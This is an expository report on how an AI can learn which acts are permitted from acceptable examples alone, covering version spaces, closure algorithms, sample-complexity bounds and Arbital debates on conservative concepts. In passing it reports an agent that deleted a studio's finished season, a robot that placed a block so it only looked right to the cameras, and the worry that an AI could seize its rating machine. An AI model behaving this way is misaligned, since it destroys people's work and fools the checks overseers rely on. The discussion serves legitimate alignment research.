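# Learning What an AI May Do from Acceptable Examples Alone

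## What is being learned, and why might there be no examples of violations?

Learning from positive examples is a branch of machine learning in which the learner sees members of a category and never a labeled non-member. When the learner is an AI system and the category is "acts that people accept", the system observes acceptable acts and must work out from these alone what else it may do. Theorists have studied the general problem since the 1960s. Researchers in robotics and AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, also have reason to study it, because examples of forbidden behavior are hard for them to get.

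An example labeled bad may rule out only one danger, and someone has to think of that danger first. In the Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a user who wants an AI to make a burrito that is safe to eat. The user shows it five burritos and five other objects. An AI that looks for the simplest rule separating the two groups has no reason to exclude poisonous burritos, since none of the five bad objects was a poisoned burrito. If the user adds a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and labels it bad, the AI may avoid botulinum but still use ricin. If the user also labels a ricin burrito bad, the AI could still use the radioactive isotope iodine-131.

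The hope is that examples of good burritos alone can provide the same protection. In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the user shows the AI 20 good burritos and it makes a 21st that is very similar. None of the 20 contains any poison, so a rule that stays close to them excludes poisons that nobody listed. It is hard to decide how close the rule should stay. Suppose a learner knows that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits, but also includes −1 and 9^999. "Primes between 3 and 19" fits too, as does "only 3, 5, 13 and 19", which excludes every wrong number but also every new one. Taylor et al. (2016) describe the same problem with screwdrivers. A system with the narrowest possible concept accepts only the 10,000 screwdrivers it has scanned, cannot copy any of them exactly, and so reports that it is unable to make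 one.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments on Arbital that narrow concepts need separate work. If some process can tell, given enough time, whether any object is a burrito, a learner rewarded by that process can stick to clear cases. Without such a process, Christiano felt "hopeless" about the AI extending the concept to new objects as its users intend. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether some process can reliably identify bad burritos, because that process could supply the missing labels. This report addresses the harder problem of what an AI can learn when nobody supplies them.

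### Why the violations are missing

Sometimes violations are rare. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), a robotics paper, notes that a robot usually runs within a safe region, so its logs contain few failures to learn from. To get more, somebody has to cause them. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, criticize earlier methods on this ground. Many explore by trial and may break the safety constraint while learning it. A more recent kind avoids live trials but still needs recordings from controllers that may have broken the constraint.

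Some violations are too harmful to commit even once. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season and months of work. That is a very informative negative example, but no one would accept such a loss to obtain it.

Some violations have no examples because nobody has imagined them, as in the burrito case. Taylor et al. add that even a large stock of bad examples may not help much, because a system that searches for the object scoring highest on a learned concept tends to find strange edge cases, which training sets rarely represent well. They quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that when an objective depends on only some of the variables, an optimizer will often push the others to extreme values. If a burrito rule ignores toxin content,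 for example, the optimizer can set it to any level.

Record-keeping is lopsided as well. In *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning*, Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) note that hospitals record confirmed cases of a disease but may leave healthy people unlabeled. They also quote Leslie Valiant, a founder of the mathematical theory of learning, who remarked in 1984 that it may be reasonable to discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants while "we may prefer not discussing the distribution of the attributes of non-elephants". There is no natural population of non-elephants to sample from, and the same is true of unacceptable acts.

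### Situations, acts and candidate rules

For example, an AI agent might manage a film studio's disks. A situation x could be "the editing disk is full", and an act y is the deletion of one file, which is a temporary file, an old log, a superseded draft or a finished edit. The permitted set K(x) contains the acts that are in fact acceptable in situation x. In this example, when the disk is full, K(x) contains the deletion of any file of the first three kinds. A violation is any act outside K(x), such as deleting a finished edit.

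A demonstration consists of a situation and one acceptable act that somebody chose in it. For example, the disk is full, and a technician deletes a temporary file. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses this set-up for answering questions, where x is a question and K(x) is the set of all its correct answers. A mathematics problem can have millions of valid written solutions, and a demonstrator may write down only one. The demonstration does not show whether other solutions are right or wrong.

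Much of the theory leaves out the situation, or includes it in the description of the act, and treats K as a single set. A positive example is then an observed member of K, such as the technician's deletion. A negative example, which the learner in this problem never gets, is a labeled violation, such as a note reading "never delete this" on a finished edit.

The description of the acts has to be rich enough to tell good from bad, because no learning rule, however cautious, can separate two acts that have the same description. Two burritos can look identical in a photograph when only one is poisoned, so the rule, according to Arbital, should cover burritos rather than pictures of them. Christiano relayed a real case from the roboticist Chelsea Finn, whose group trained a robot to recognize when a block was in a slot and then to put it there. The robot placed the block so that it looked to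 the cameras as if it were in the slot, when it was far away. As Christiano recalled it, adding the positions of the robot's joints to the data fixed the problem.

The hypothesis class H is the collection of candidate rules that the learner considers, each of them a possible K. For the disk agent, let there be three:

- Narrow permits deleting temporary files and logs.
- Middle permits deleting temporary files, logs and drafts.
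- Everything permits all deletions, finished edits included.

Realizability is the assumption that the true permitted set is one of the candidates. It holds if the true set is Middle. It fails if the studio accepts deleting drafts but needs to keep its logs, because none of the three rules matches that. The version space is the set of candidates that fit every example so far. It contains all three rules at the start, and only Middle and Everything after the technician deletes a draft.

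### Two errors with unequal costs

Let ĥ be the set of acts the learner ends up allowing. A false permission is an act in ĥ but outside K, such as deleting a finished edit. A false prohibition is an act in K but outside ĥ, such as deleting an old draft. If the agent refuses to delete the draft, it wastes some disk space until a person steps in, but if it deletes the finished edit, it may destroy the season.

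A guarantee of one-sided error means that the learner makes false prohibitions only, as when the disk agent may wrongly refuse drafts and never deletes a finished edit. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, used the term for learned programs that never answer yes wrongly and answer no wrongly on only a small fraction of the positive examples. Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026), in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?*, write the requirement like this. With probability at least 1 − δ,

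ĥ ⊆ K and Pr(y ∉ ĥ) ≤ ε,

where y is a fresh draw from the distribution that produces the positive examples. The first part forbids false permissions outright. The second keeps false prohibitions down to a share ε of what comes up.

Valiant's 1984 paper ruled out false positives for technical reasons rather than for safety. The classes it studied could be learned without them, and allowing them would have required a probability distribution over the non-members. Hanneke and colleagues instead argue that in many applications a false positive does far more harm than a false negative.

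The alternative is to require only that the sum of the two errors be small, which is how Ben-David and colleagues measure success. *Deterministic Proper Positive-Only Learning Is Independent of ZFC* (2026) describes the one-sided model as the more restrictive of the two. But a small sum is a weak guarantee for the film studio, since a total error of one percent could consist entirely of deleted edits.

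A commenter on Arbital suggested training a classifier with false permissions weighted 100 times as heavily as false prohibitions. This is sensible when the data include violations, but without them every rule has a measured false-permission rate of zero, so the extra weight penalizes none of them.

### Why positive examples never refute a rule that is too permissive

The disk agent shows the problem in miniature. Here is what each possible observation does to each candidate:

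| Acceptable deletion observed | Narrow | Middle | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary file | fits | fits | fits |
| Log | fits | fits | fits |
| Draft | refuted | fits | fits |
| Finished edit | refuted | refuted | fits |

If Middle is correct, the case in the last row never occurs. The technician will eventually delete a draft, which rules out Narrow, but no number of acceptable examples will rule out Everything.

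A positive example y refutes a rule h only if y lies outside h. Every positive example lies inside K, so if h contains all of K, no positive example can refute it. More positive examples can therefore eliminate rules that forbid something acceptable, but not a rule whose only fault is that it permits too much. The rule "everything is permitted" contains every possible K, so it fits any set of positive examples. An assumption about how the examples arose might make that rule improbable, but the examples cannot contradict it. A single negative example, such as the note on the finished edit, would eliminate it.

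With only acceptable examples, the usual method of picking any rule that fits the data fails, because the rule that permits everything always fits. The problem has little to do with how complicated the rules are. Hanneke and colleagues consider a class made up of the rule that permits everything and, for each act, the rule that permits everything except that act. If there are infinitely many acts, then after a thousand positive examples, any act not among them could still be the forbidden one. A learner that relies on this data alone and must never give a false permission can allow only the acts it has seen.

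With the three disk rules the learner can do better, because the surviving candidates agree on something: they all permit temporary files and logs. That area of agreement is the closure, the cautious learner's answer. The theory describes it with a few more terms, here with the disk agent as the instance:

| Term | Meaning | Instance |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | The acts that every rule in the version space permits | After one deleted temporary file: temporary files and logs |
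| Intersection-closed class | A class in which the overlap of any two rules is itself a rule of the class | The three disk rules qualify. A class with only "temporary files and logs" and "temporary files and drafts" does not, because it lacks "temporary files" |
| Coverage | The share of permitted acts that the learner allows, counting each act as often as it occurs | If drafts make up 10% of acceptable deletions, a learner that refuses only drafts has 90% coverage |
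| Sample complexity | The number of examples needed to reach a stated error with a stated confidence | 29 examples give the learner that allows only the closure at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047 |
| VC dimension | The size of the largest set of acts that the class can divide into permitted and forbidden in every possible way | 1. The class can permit or forbid drafts, but no rule permits finished edits while forbidding drafts |

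### Recognizing, choosing and certifying

"Learning what is permitted" can mean three different tasks. Suppose the agent has seen one acceptable deletion, of a temporary file, and all three rules are still possible.

Recognizing means sorting acts into permitted and forbidden, so that ĥ comes close to K. The agent can't yet do this for drafts, which Narrow forbids and Middle permits. Choosing means producing one member of K(x) in situation x. The agent can already do this by deleting another temporary file, even though it is unsure about drafts. Joshi and colleagues study choosing and argue that it is the task a language model faces when it learns from expert answers, since a user needs only one good answer.

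To certify another system, the certifier has to decide whether G ⊆ K, where G is the set of that system's acts. A single violation in G makes the answer no. The disk agent could certify a cleaning script that deletes only logs, but it could not yet judge one that deletes drafts. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, set up this problem for false statements by language models, with an example from arithmetic. The candidates are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on, and the truth is the even numbers. The certifier sees only even numbers, and from these it has to pass a system that outputs multiples of 4 and reject one that outputs multiples of 3. Success at choosing is therefore little evidence that the same data would be enough for certifying.

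### Four standing assumptions

Most of the guarantees in this field rest on some version of four assumptions, and they can fail when one of these does.

The examples must be truly acceptable. If the technician once deleted a finished edit by mistake and the log records it as normal work, the agent will discard Narrow and Middle and keep only Everything. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) presents a method for inferring constraints that several demonstrators share, and lists safe demonstrations among its main limiting assumptions. The true rule must also be among the candidates, which is the realizability assumption. The safety half of the guarantee depends only on these two conditions. If both hold, the true rule is always in the version space, so whatever all the surviving rules permit is in fact permitted, regardless of how few examples there are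 or how they were produced.

The other two assumptions concern coverage. The first is that the examples should be independent draws from one distribution. If a technician deletes fifty temporary files in one afternoon, that makes fifty examples, but they give almost no information about how often drafts come up. The second is that the cases the agent meets in use should resemble those in training. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, measures the learner's error on the same distribution that supplies its examples, as is standard. An agent with 90% coverage in an ordinary month could refuse most of its work in a month when the studio is mainly clearing out drafts. The refusals would inconvenience the studio, but no finished edits would be lost.

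## What does the most cautious rule permit?

The cautious learner from the previous section first finds the version space and then permits only the closure, which is what every surviving rule permits.

The first step goes back to *Version Spaces* (1977), by the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. A program that holds one guess at a time may have to backtrack when a new example contradicts the guess. Mitchell's method avoids this by tracking all the rules consistent with the data and eliminating any that conflict with a new example. The paper discusses the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. Mitchell's data included negative examples, so the method could also eliminate rules that were too broad.

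Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth (1990), in *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, give the standard definition of the second step. Let S be the set of examples and H the hypothesis class. Then

V(S) = {h ∈ H : S ⊆ h} is the version space, and

C(S) = the intersection of all h in V(S) is the closure.

The closure algorithm always answers with C(S). If the class is intersection-closed, C(S) is the smallest rule in the class that contains every example. Otherwise, C(S) may not be in the class, but the algorithm can still answer with it.

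The learner rarely has to list the candidate rules. The textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* describes an algorithm called FIND-S, which starts from the rule that permits nothing and loosens it just enough to admit each positive example. In the chapter's example, the program learns on which days a man named Aldo enjoys his water sport. The first good day is sunny and warm with normal humidity, strong wind, warm water and a steady forecast, so the first rule permits only days that match this description. The second good day differs only in having high humidity, so the program drops the humidity condition. A later good day has cool water and a changing forecast, so the program drops those two conditions as well, and the rule now permits any sunny, warm day with strong wind. The program stores only one rule at a time, although the class contains 973 different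 rules.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around a hospital, and an act is a trip at some speed with some load. The designers assume that the acceptable trips form a box: speed has a lowest and a highest acceptable value, load does too, and every combination within those limits is fine. H is the set of all such boxes. The staff have accepted five trips:

| Trip | Speed (m/s) | Load (kg) | Closure after this trip |
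|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 6 | 0.4 m/s with 6 kg only |
| 2 | 0.7 | 9 | 0.4–0.7 m/s, 6–9 kg |
| 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 0.4–0.9 m/s, 2–9 kg |
| 4 | 1.1 | 5 | 0.4–1.1 m/s, 2–9 kg |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 | no change |

Infinitely many boxes still fit, namely all those that reach at least from 0.4 to 1.1 m/s and from 2 to 9 kg. The smallest of them lies inside all the others, so it is their overlap and therefore the closure. Three new trips then come out as follows:

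| New trip | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 m/s, 8 kg | Permit | Every surviving box contains it |
| 1.1 m/s, 9 kg | Permit | It is a corner of the smallest box, so every surviving box contains it |
| 1.3 m/s, 5 kg | Refuse | A box that ends at 1.1 m/s fits all five trips and excludes it |

The refused speed of 1.3 m/s may still be safe, since a box that ends at 1.5 m/s fits the five trips equally well and permits it. Positive examples never rule out very large boxes, so they can never prove that a trip is a violation. The learner refuses any trip that the examples don't show to be acceptable.

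The second trip in the table may not be acceptable. Nobody has seen the robot carry 9 kg at 1.1 m/s. Its fastest trip had a load of 5 kg, and it carried 9 kg at only 0.7 m/s. The faster trip with 9 kg is permitted only on the assumption that the acceptable trips form a box. Suppose the true limit is 7 kg·m/s on speed times load, which determines how hard the robot is to stop. All five observed trips are within that limit (the highest comes to 6.3), but 9 kg at 1.1 m/s, the corner of the box, comes to 9.9 and exceeds it. An agent with an incentive to move as much weight as fast as possible would choose that corner. Arbital warns more generally that under enough optimization pressure, even a narrow concept may turn out to contain some dangerous instances.

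The closure can also be too strict. This robot refuses to carry 5 kg at 0.3 m/s, although most people would expect a slower trip to be at least as safe. If the designers are sure that slower and lighter trips are always acceptable, they can restrict H to boxes that start at zero. The same five trips then give a closure of 0–1.1 m/s and 0–9 kg, which covers about twice the area on a chart of speed against load. The extra permissions come from the designers' assumption.

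Suppose the staff accept a sixth trip, at 1.4 m/s with 3 kg. In the original class of boxes, this eliminates every box whose top speed is below 1.4 m/s. The closure grows to 0.4–1.4 m/s and 2–9 kg, and its area rises by 43%, from 4.9 to 7.0. The robot may now make the trip at 1.3 m/s with 5 kg that it refused before. It may also carry 9 kg at 1.4 m/s, which is farther from anything the staff have seen than any trip it was permitted before. A sixth trip at 0.8 m/s with 5 kg would not have changed the closure, because it was already inside.

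More examples never shrink the closure, because fewer rules fit them all, and the overlap of fewer rules is the same size or larger. The learner doesn't have to remember every example. Helmbold and colleagues store only a "minimal spanning set", a smallest group of examples that gives the same closure. Here trips 1 to 4 are enough, so the learner can forget trip 5.

### Why the closure is safe and nothing larger is

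Two short proofs explain why the closure has a special place in this subject.

**The closure contains no violation.** If the true permitted set K is one of the candidates and every example in S is acceptable, then C(S) ⊆ K.

*Proof.* Every example lies in K, so K fits the examples and belongs to V(S). An act in C(S) lies in every member of V(S), so it lies in K.

The textbook chapter gives essentially this argument for a learner that answers only when all the surviving rules agree. If the true rule is in the class, the learner's answers follow deductively from the data. A single trip gives the robot a closure of one point, which is safe but very small. How fast the closure grows depends on the class. Auer and Ortner proved that, for intersection-closed classes, the number of examples needed rises only slightly faster than the VC dimension.

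**A learner that must be certain cannot go beyond the closure.** If a learner has only S and H to go on, and must never permit a violation whichever candidate is the true one, then every act it permits lies in C(S).

*Proof.* Suppose the learner permits an act y outside C(S). Then some rule h in V(S) does not contain y. But h contains all of S, so the learner could have received the same examples if h were the true permitted set. The learner would then still have permitted y, which would have been a violation.

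Two hospitals could have different true speed limits, 1.5 m/s and 1.1 m/s, while their staff accept the same five trips. The robot has the same information in both, so if it permits itself 1.3 m/s in the first hospital, it does the same in the second, where that speed is a violation.

Together the proofs show that the closure permits the most of any answer that is certain to be safe, so "most cautious" is a slightly misleading name for it. A learner could be more cautious, for example by repeating only trips it has already seen, but it would be no safer if the assumptions hold. To permit more than the closure does, a learner must either accept some risk or have information beyond S and H, such as a person's answers to its questions or knowledge of how the examples came about.

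The first proof also implies that, in an intersection-closed class, labeled violations would not let the cautious learner permit anything more. If someone tells the robot that 1.6 m/s with 5 kg is unacceptable, this rules out many large boxes but not the smallest one, so the closure stays the same. FIND-S ignores negative examples altogether. The textbook chapter justifies this on the grounds that the smallest fitting rule lies inside the true one and so can never contain a violation.

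Examples of violations can help in other classes. Suppose the disk agent has only two candidates, "temporary files and logs" and "temporary files and drafts", and has seen one deleted temporary file. Its closure is temporary files alone. If somebody labels the deletion of a log as a violation, the first candidate is ruled out and the agent may delete drafts as well.

### Simple rules and cautious rules

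Most learning methods prefer the simplest rule that fits the data. Yudkowsky's number example shows how far this can be from the cautious choice. Arbital lists four rules that fit:

| Rule | New numbers it admits |
|---|---|
| All odd numbers | infinitely many |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 7, 9, 11, 15, 17 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 7, 11, 17 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | none |

The first rule is the simplest. Choosing the simplest rule can go wrong, as Arbital illustrates with an early proposal to train an AI on smiling faces as examples of good outcomes. The simplest concept of a smile might include molecule-sized smiley faces, and an AI can make far more of those than of real smiles. A narrower concept might include only smiles on human heads. Yudkowsky regards that as closer to what people meant, but not as a solution to alignment.

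Each rule in the table permits everything the rule below it permits, so if all four are candidates, their overlap is the last one, the bare list. This rule is safe even without the realizability assumption, because it permits only acts that people have already accepted. But it is useless, because it never permits anything new. A robot that followed it could repeat only five exact combinations of speed and load, and would have to refuse a parcel of 4.1 kg.

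If the designers remove the bare list from the class, the closure becomes the primes from 3 to 19, and the learner permits three numbers that were not on the list. If they remove the primes as well, the closure becomes the odd numbers from 3 to 19, and the learner permits five numbers that were not on the list. But if the true category was the primes, this last learner wrongly permits 9 and 15. Each time the designers remove a candidate, they may gain some useful permissions, but they are betting that the candidate was not the true one. They have to choose which bets to make, because the closure algorithm only computes the consequences.

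Yudkowsky answers that the rule should be both simple and narrow, which excludes a bare list of the examples because a list is not simple. This is reasonable for a million examples but less clear for four numbers, because simplicity depends on the language the learner writes its rules in. In a language with no word for "prime", writing out 3, 5, 13 and 19 may take less space than defining a prime.

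If the designers try to avoid assumptions by allowing every conceivable rule, the learner can't generalize beyond its examples. The textbook chapter shows this with the water-sport example, which has 96 possible kinds of day and therefore 2^96 possible sets of good days. For every surviving rule that includes a given unseen day, there is another that differs only in leaving that day out, and it also fits the examples. Exactly half of the surviving rules therefore include any given unseen day. The rules all agree only on the days already seen, so the closure contains just the examples. The chapter calls this the "futility of bias-free learning".

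### The debate on Arbital

Some commenters on Arbital suspected that conservative concepts were a familiar technique under a new name, and one asked whether the idea was just a simple classifier that avoids false positives. Yudkowsky answered that every classifier is in some sense supposed to avoid false positives, so a proposal has to specify how. His proposal was motivated by the worry that the training data may be ambiguous in ways nobody has noticed. The AI would then lack the information to work out what its users meant, and the best it could do would be to stay very close to the accepted examples.

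The commenter who wanted to weight false permissions 100 times as heavily wrote the idea down as a loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize:

100(1 − λ) × (false-permission rate) + (1 − λ) × (false-prohibition rate) + λ × (complexity)

Here λ sets how much simplicity counts. Without labeled violations, the first term is always zero, and the remaining terms favor the wrong rule, one that permits everything. That rule makes no false prohibitions and is about as simple as a rule can be, so it has the lowest loss.

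The same commenter made the better suggestion that, if conservative concepts are different at all, the difference should come from detecting ambiguity and from "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning. A KWIK learner may say "I don't know" and defer to a person a limited number of times, but whenever it does answer, it must be right. In an example from Arbital, all the training pictures of camouflaged tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of empty forest on cloudy days, so the intended concept could be tanks, sunny days or bright images. A KWIK learner shown a tank under clouds would ask. With nobody to ask, it would have to treat "I don't know" as a refusal, and it would accept only tanks in bright sunshine, where all three concepts overlap.

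So the commenter was largely right. Once the candidate rules are fixed, conservatism amounts to the closure, and the idea of taking only actions that every surviving rule permits is decades old. The older theory leaves open which candidates to include, and Yudkowsky was trying to address that by asking for rules that are simple as well as narrow.

Christiano (2016) saw little hope for narrow concepts when no process can judge the burritos. When one can, he thought ordinary training should already lead to cautious behavior, leaving little need for narrow concepts.

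Yudkowsky questioned both claims. Generalizing narrowly from sample burritos seemed much simpler to him than defining an ideal test, which would have to cover every poison that people could detect with enough computing power. He also asked whether Christiano was assuming that the AI could not seize control of the rating machine, and that the machine would not miss poisons its builders did not know about.

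Christiano replied that it depends on how powerful the judge has to be. An extremely powerful judge would be very hard to build, but the prospects are better if the judge has to be only modestly more powerful than the AI that makes the burritos. The judge needs to examine only about 1% of the burritos, so it could spend 50 times as many resources on each as the AI did. Christiano thought that a modestly more powerful judge would probably be enough but was "certainly not sure". Just asking the judge to rate the finished burrito would not work, and Christiano called finding a strategy that does work the biggest open problem for the approach.

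The two proofs partly support both positions. They show that a learner without a judge can, in principle, extend its permissions to new acts without ever permitting a violation. But it needs a class of rules that contains the true one and is small enough for the overlap to be useful. An engineer may be able to defend such a class for speeds and loads. For burritos, the class would have to include a rule that excludes every poison and every other hazard, and if the designers could write that rule down, they would hardly need the examples. Christiano's pessimism seems justified for concepts of that kind, unless somebody finds a description of burritos in which the safe ones form a simple region.

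In another exchange on Arbital, a commenter proposed giving the AI a probability distribution over what "burrito" might mean and having it make the object most likely to be one. If every surviving rule has nonzero probability, an act is certain to be acceptable exactly when all of those rules permit it, so an AI that picks the act most likely to be acceptable will pick one from the closure. Yudkowsky objected that an AI shown fresh burritos as good examples and stale ones as bad might remove every trace of staleness and keep going, far past anything a person would call fresh. A hypothesis that burritos can be too fresh would stop it, but Yudkowsky saw no guarantee that the AI would have one. Here too, the outcome depends on whether the right narrow rule is among the candidates.

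### Turner's volume penalty

For an image classifier or a language model, nobody can list the candidate rules or compute their overlap. The alignment researcher Alex Turner proposed a rough substitute in *Open-Category Classification*. An ordinary cat classifier sorts all possible images into cats and non-cats, and each group includes a vast number of images unlike anything in the training data. Turner wanted a classifier that labels nearly all possible images "unknown" and accepts as cats only those in a small, simple region around the training examples of cats.

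The proposal adds a third penalty to the usual two. In its additive form, training minimizes

(errors on the examples) + λ × (complexity) + g(V),

where V is the share of the input space that the classifier does not label "unknown", and g turns that share into a penalty of useful size. The complexity term is there to prevent the region from shrinking to a contorted shape around the individual examples. A comment under the post considered multiplying the errors by the volume instead. That fails, because a classifier that labels everything "unknown" has a volume of zero, which cancels all its errors.

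For the robot, the smallest box containing all the trips is the closure, so a mild volume penalty gives the same answer, but a stronger one can give a different answer. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each refused example and 0.4 for each unit of area (1 m/s by 1 kg). All five original trips are then worth including. If the staff accept one more trip, at 2 m/s with 3 kg, stretching the box to include it adds about 2.5 to the penalty, while refusing it adds only 1. The classifier therefore leaves it out, although people accepted it. As similar trips accumulate, the total penalty for refusing them grows until the boundary moves. Turner considered the pressure to keep the volume small desirable, and it does give some protection against an example accepted by mistake, which the closure algorithm lacks.

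Penalizing volume also gives up the guarantee. If the two disk rules are "temporary files and logs" and "temporary files and drafts", and there are fewer logs than drafts, a classifier that minimizes volume will choose the rule with logs after seeing one deleted temporary file. It will then permit deleting logs, which is a violation if the studio needs them. The closure would have permitted deleting only temporary files. Volume is also a poor measure of danger. Burritos with a trace of botulinum toxin may occupy a tiny part of the space of burritos, so excluding them hardly lowers the penalty.

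Measuring the volume is the main practical difficulty. It is easy for a decision tree, a program that classifies by a series of yes-or-no tests, because one can count the possible inputs that reach each outcome and add them up. For neural networks, Turner's preferred idea was to compress the images into a description with far fewer dimensions and measure the volume there. Almost all the volume of a ball with many dimensions lies near its surface. With 50 dimensions, for example, the outer tenth of the radius holds more than 99% of it. A program could therefore probe inward from several directions until it hits the edge of the region, and ignore what is inside. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Turner had not tested the proposal, and suggested starting with input spaces small enough for a computer to count every possible input, and comparing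 a classifier trained with the penalty to one trained without it.

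## Which rules can be learned this way, and how many examples does it take?

If the true rule is among the candidates, the closure never includes a violation, but it may stay so small that the learner refuses almost everything. For some classes of rules, it soon grows to cover nearly all of the permitted set, but for others it never does, no matter how many examples the learner sees.

Natarajan proved which classes are which, for acts described by n yes/no features. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must output a rule from the class that contains no violation and misses at most a share ε of the acceptable acts that come up. The learner has to manage this for every true rule in the class and for every way of distributing the examples over the permitted acts. The number of examples may grow like a power of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, but not exponentially. Natarajan's theorem is that such a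 learner exists exactly when the class meets two conditions:

- It is intersection-closed. (Two rules may also have no overlap at all.)
- Its "dimension", which here means the logarithm to base 2 of the number of rules, grows no faster than a power of n.

The size condition excludes classes like the class of every conceivable rule. That class is intersection-closed, but it leaves the learner unable to generalize, as in the water-sport example. With 20 features there are about a million possible acts, so the dimension of that class is also about a million.

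### The proof

If the class meets both conditions, the overlap of the surviving rules is also a rule in the class, so the learner can output the closure, which contains no violation. We still need to show that the closure is large enough.

Take any rule h that misses more than ε of the acceptable acts that come up. A random example falls inside h with probability less than 1 − ε, so m independent examples all fall inside h with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The class has |H| rules, so the probability that even one such poor rule contains all m examples is at most |H|e^(−εm). The closure does contain all m examples. If |H|e^(−εm) is at most δ, the closure is therefore a good rule with probability at least 1 − δ. Solving for m gives

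m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For the three disk rules, with 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this comes to 10 × (ln 3 + ln 20), or 41 examples. The exact answer was 29. The formula overshoots because it adds the chances of failure for all three rules, although these overlap. Any set of examples that fits inside Narrow also fits inside Middle.

For the other direction, suppose the class contains two rules f and g but not their overlap. Let the examples be drawn uniformly from the overlap, and set ε below the probability of any single act in it. The data are then the same whether f or g is true, so a safe output must lie inside the overlap. With ε this small, the output also cannot miss any act in the overlap, so it must equal the overlap, which is not in the class. More examples don't help, since they all come from the overlap too.

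The disk agent has this problem when its only candidate rules are "temporary files and logs" and "temporary files and drafts" and every example is a temporary file. Whichever rule it picks would permit a violation in a studio where the other rule is correct.

The size condition is also necessary. Natarajan shows that a class of dimension D can divide some set of at least D/(n + 2) acts into permitted and forbidden in every possible way. Any combination of these acts could be the permitted ones, so the learner can permit only those it has seen. If D grows faster than any power of n, so does the number of acts the learner needs to see.

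### Checklists

Suppose the studio describes each file by 20 yes/no features, such as whether it has a backup and whether a program has it open. A checklist says of each feature that it must be "yes", must be "no" or doesn't matter, and it permits a deletion that meets every condition. There are 3^20 checklists, about 3.5 billion. The overlap of two checklists is the checklist with the conditions of both, so the class is intersection-closed. With ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives

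20 × (20 ln 3 + ln 20) = 20 × (21.97 + 3.00) ≈ 500 examples.

Doubling the number of features to 40 squares the number of rules but raises the number of examples needed only to 939. Raising confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only 78 more. Coverage has a larger effect because m is proportional to 1/ε, so raising it from 95% to 99.5% brings the total to about 5,000.

Valiant's procedure finds the closure by starting with all 40 possible conditions, two for each feature, and deleting every condition that any example violates. The first example eliminates 20 of them, one from each contradictory pair. After that, the procedure works like FIND-S.

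Kearns, Li and colleagues, in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, illustrate the procedure with lions. Suppose an animal is a lion exactly when it is a large mammal with claws and four legs. The learner sees only lions, and since about half of them have no mane, it soon drops the condition "has a mane". If very small lions exist but are too rare to appear in the sample, the learner keeps a size condition that it should have dropped. It then rejects a few real lions, and ε allows for this error. If by bad luck every lion in the sample came from a circus and could walk on two legs, the learner may keep that ability as a condition and reject most lions. The parameter δ limits the chance of such a sample.

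The figure of 500 is a worst-case guarantee, and it is not far above what some cases need. Suppose the studio accepts every deletion. In its log, 90% of deletions happen to meet the same 20 conditions, and the other 10% are split equally among 20 rare kinds, each of which breaks a different condition. The agent refuses each rare kind until it has seen an example of it. To refuse no more than 5% of deletions, it has to see at least ten of the 20 kinds, and it needs a little over 200 examples to do so with 95% confidence.

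Someone who knew the rule could teach it with far fewer examples than the hundreds needed when examples are chosen at random. Two are enough for any checklist if both meet its conditions and they differ in every feature that doesn't matter, because the procedure then deletes exactly the conditions that don't belong. Natarajan proves a weaker version for every intersection-closed class, in which each rule has a "signature", a set of examples whose closure is that rule and whose size is at most the dimension of the class.

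Labeled violations would also reduce the number of examples needed to learn a checklist. Kearns and colleagues report that when the checklist is short, a learner given both acceptable examples and violations needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. A learner given only acceptable examples has to see each irrelevant condition broken in some acceptable example. It can still learn the checklist, whereas no algorithm can do so from violations alone.

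The same procedure works if a condition may include an alternative, such as "the file has a backup or is temporary", but it needs more examples. With 20 features there are 800 possible conditions with one or two parts, and so up to 2^800 lists of conditions. The formula then gives about 11,150 examples.

### Boxes

The hospital robot's class contains infinitely many boxes, so the formula with ln|H| gives no answer unless the designers round speed and load to a finite number of values. If each takes 20 possible values, there are 44,100 boxes, and the robot needs 274 examples. If each takes 1,000, it needs 585. The formula therefore requires more examples for the same robot when its instruments are more precise.

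A different argument avoids counting rules. The true box has four sides. From each side, draw a strip inward, just wide enough to hold a share ε/4 of the acceptable trips that come up. If at least one example lands in each strip, the closure reaches into all four, and whatever it misses lies within the strips. It then misses at most ε in total. One particular strip stays empty with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm/4), so the chance that any of the four stays empty is at most 4e^(−εm/4). With d features there are 2d sides, and the same reasoning gives

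m ≥ (2d/ε) ln(2d/δ).

For speed and load, with ε = δ = 0.05, this is 80 × ln 80, or about 351 trips. The guarantee holds however the acceptable trips are distributed. If they were spread evenly over the true box, about 155 would be enough.

Kearns and colleagues' formula for checklists has the same form, with the number of yes/no features in place of d, because a checklist is a box whose features take only two values. For 20 features, it gives 5,348 examples, over ten times the number obtained by counting rules. Both guarantees are correct, so the studio can rely on the smaller number.

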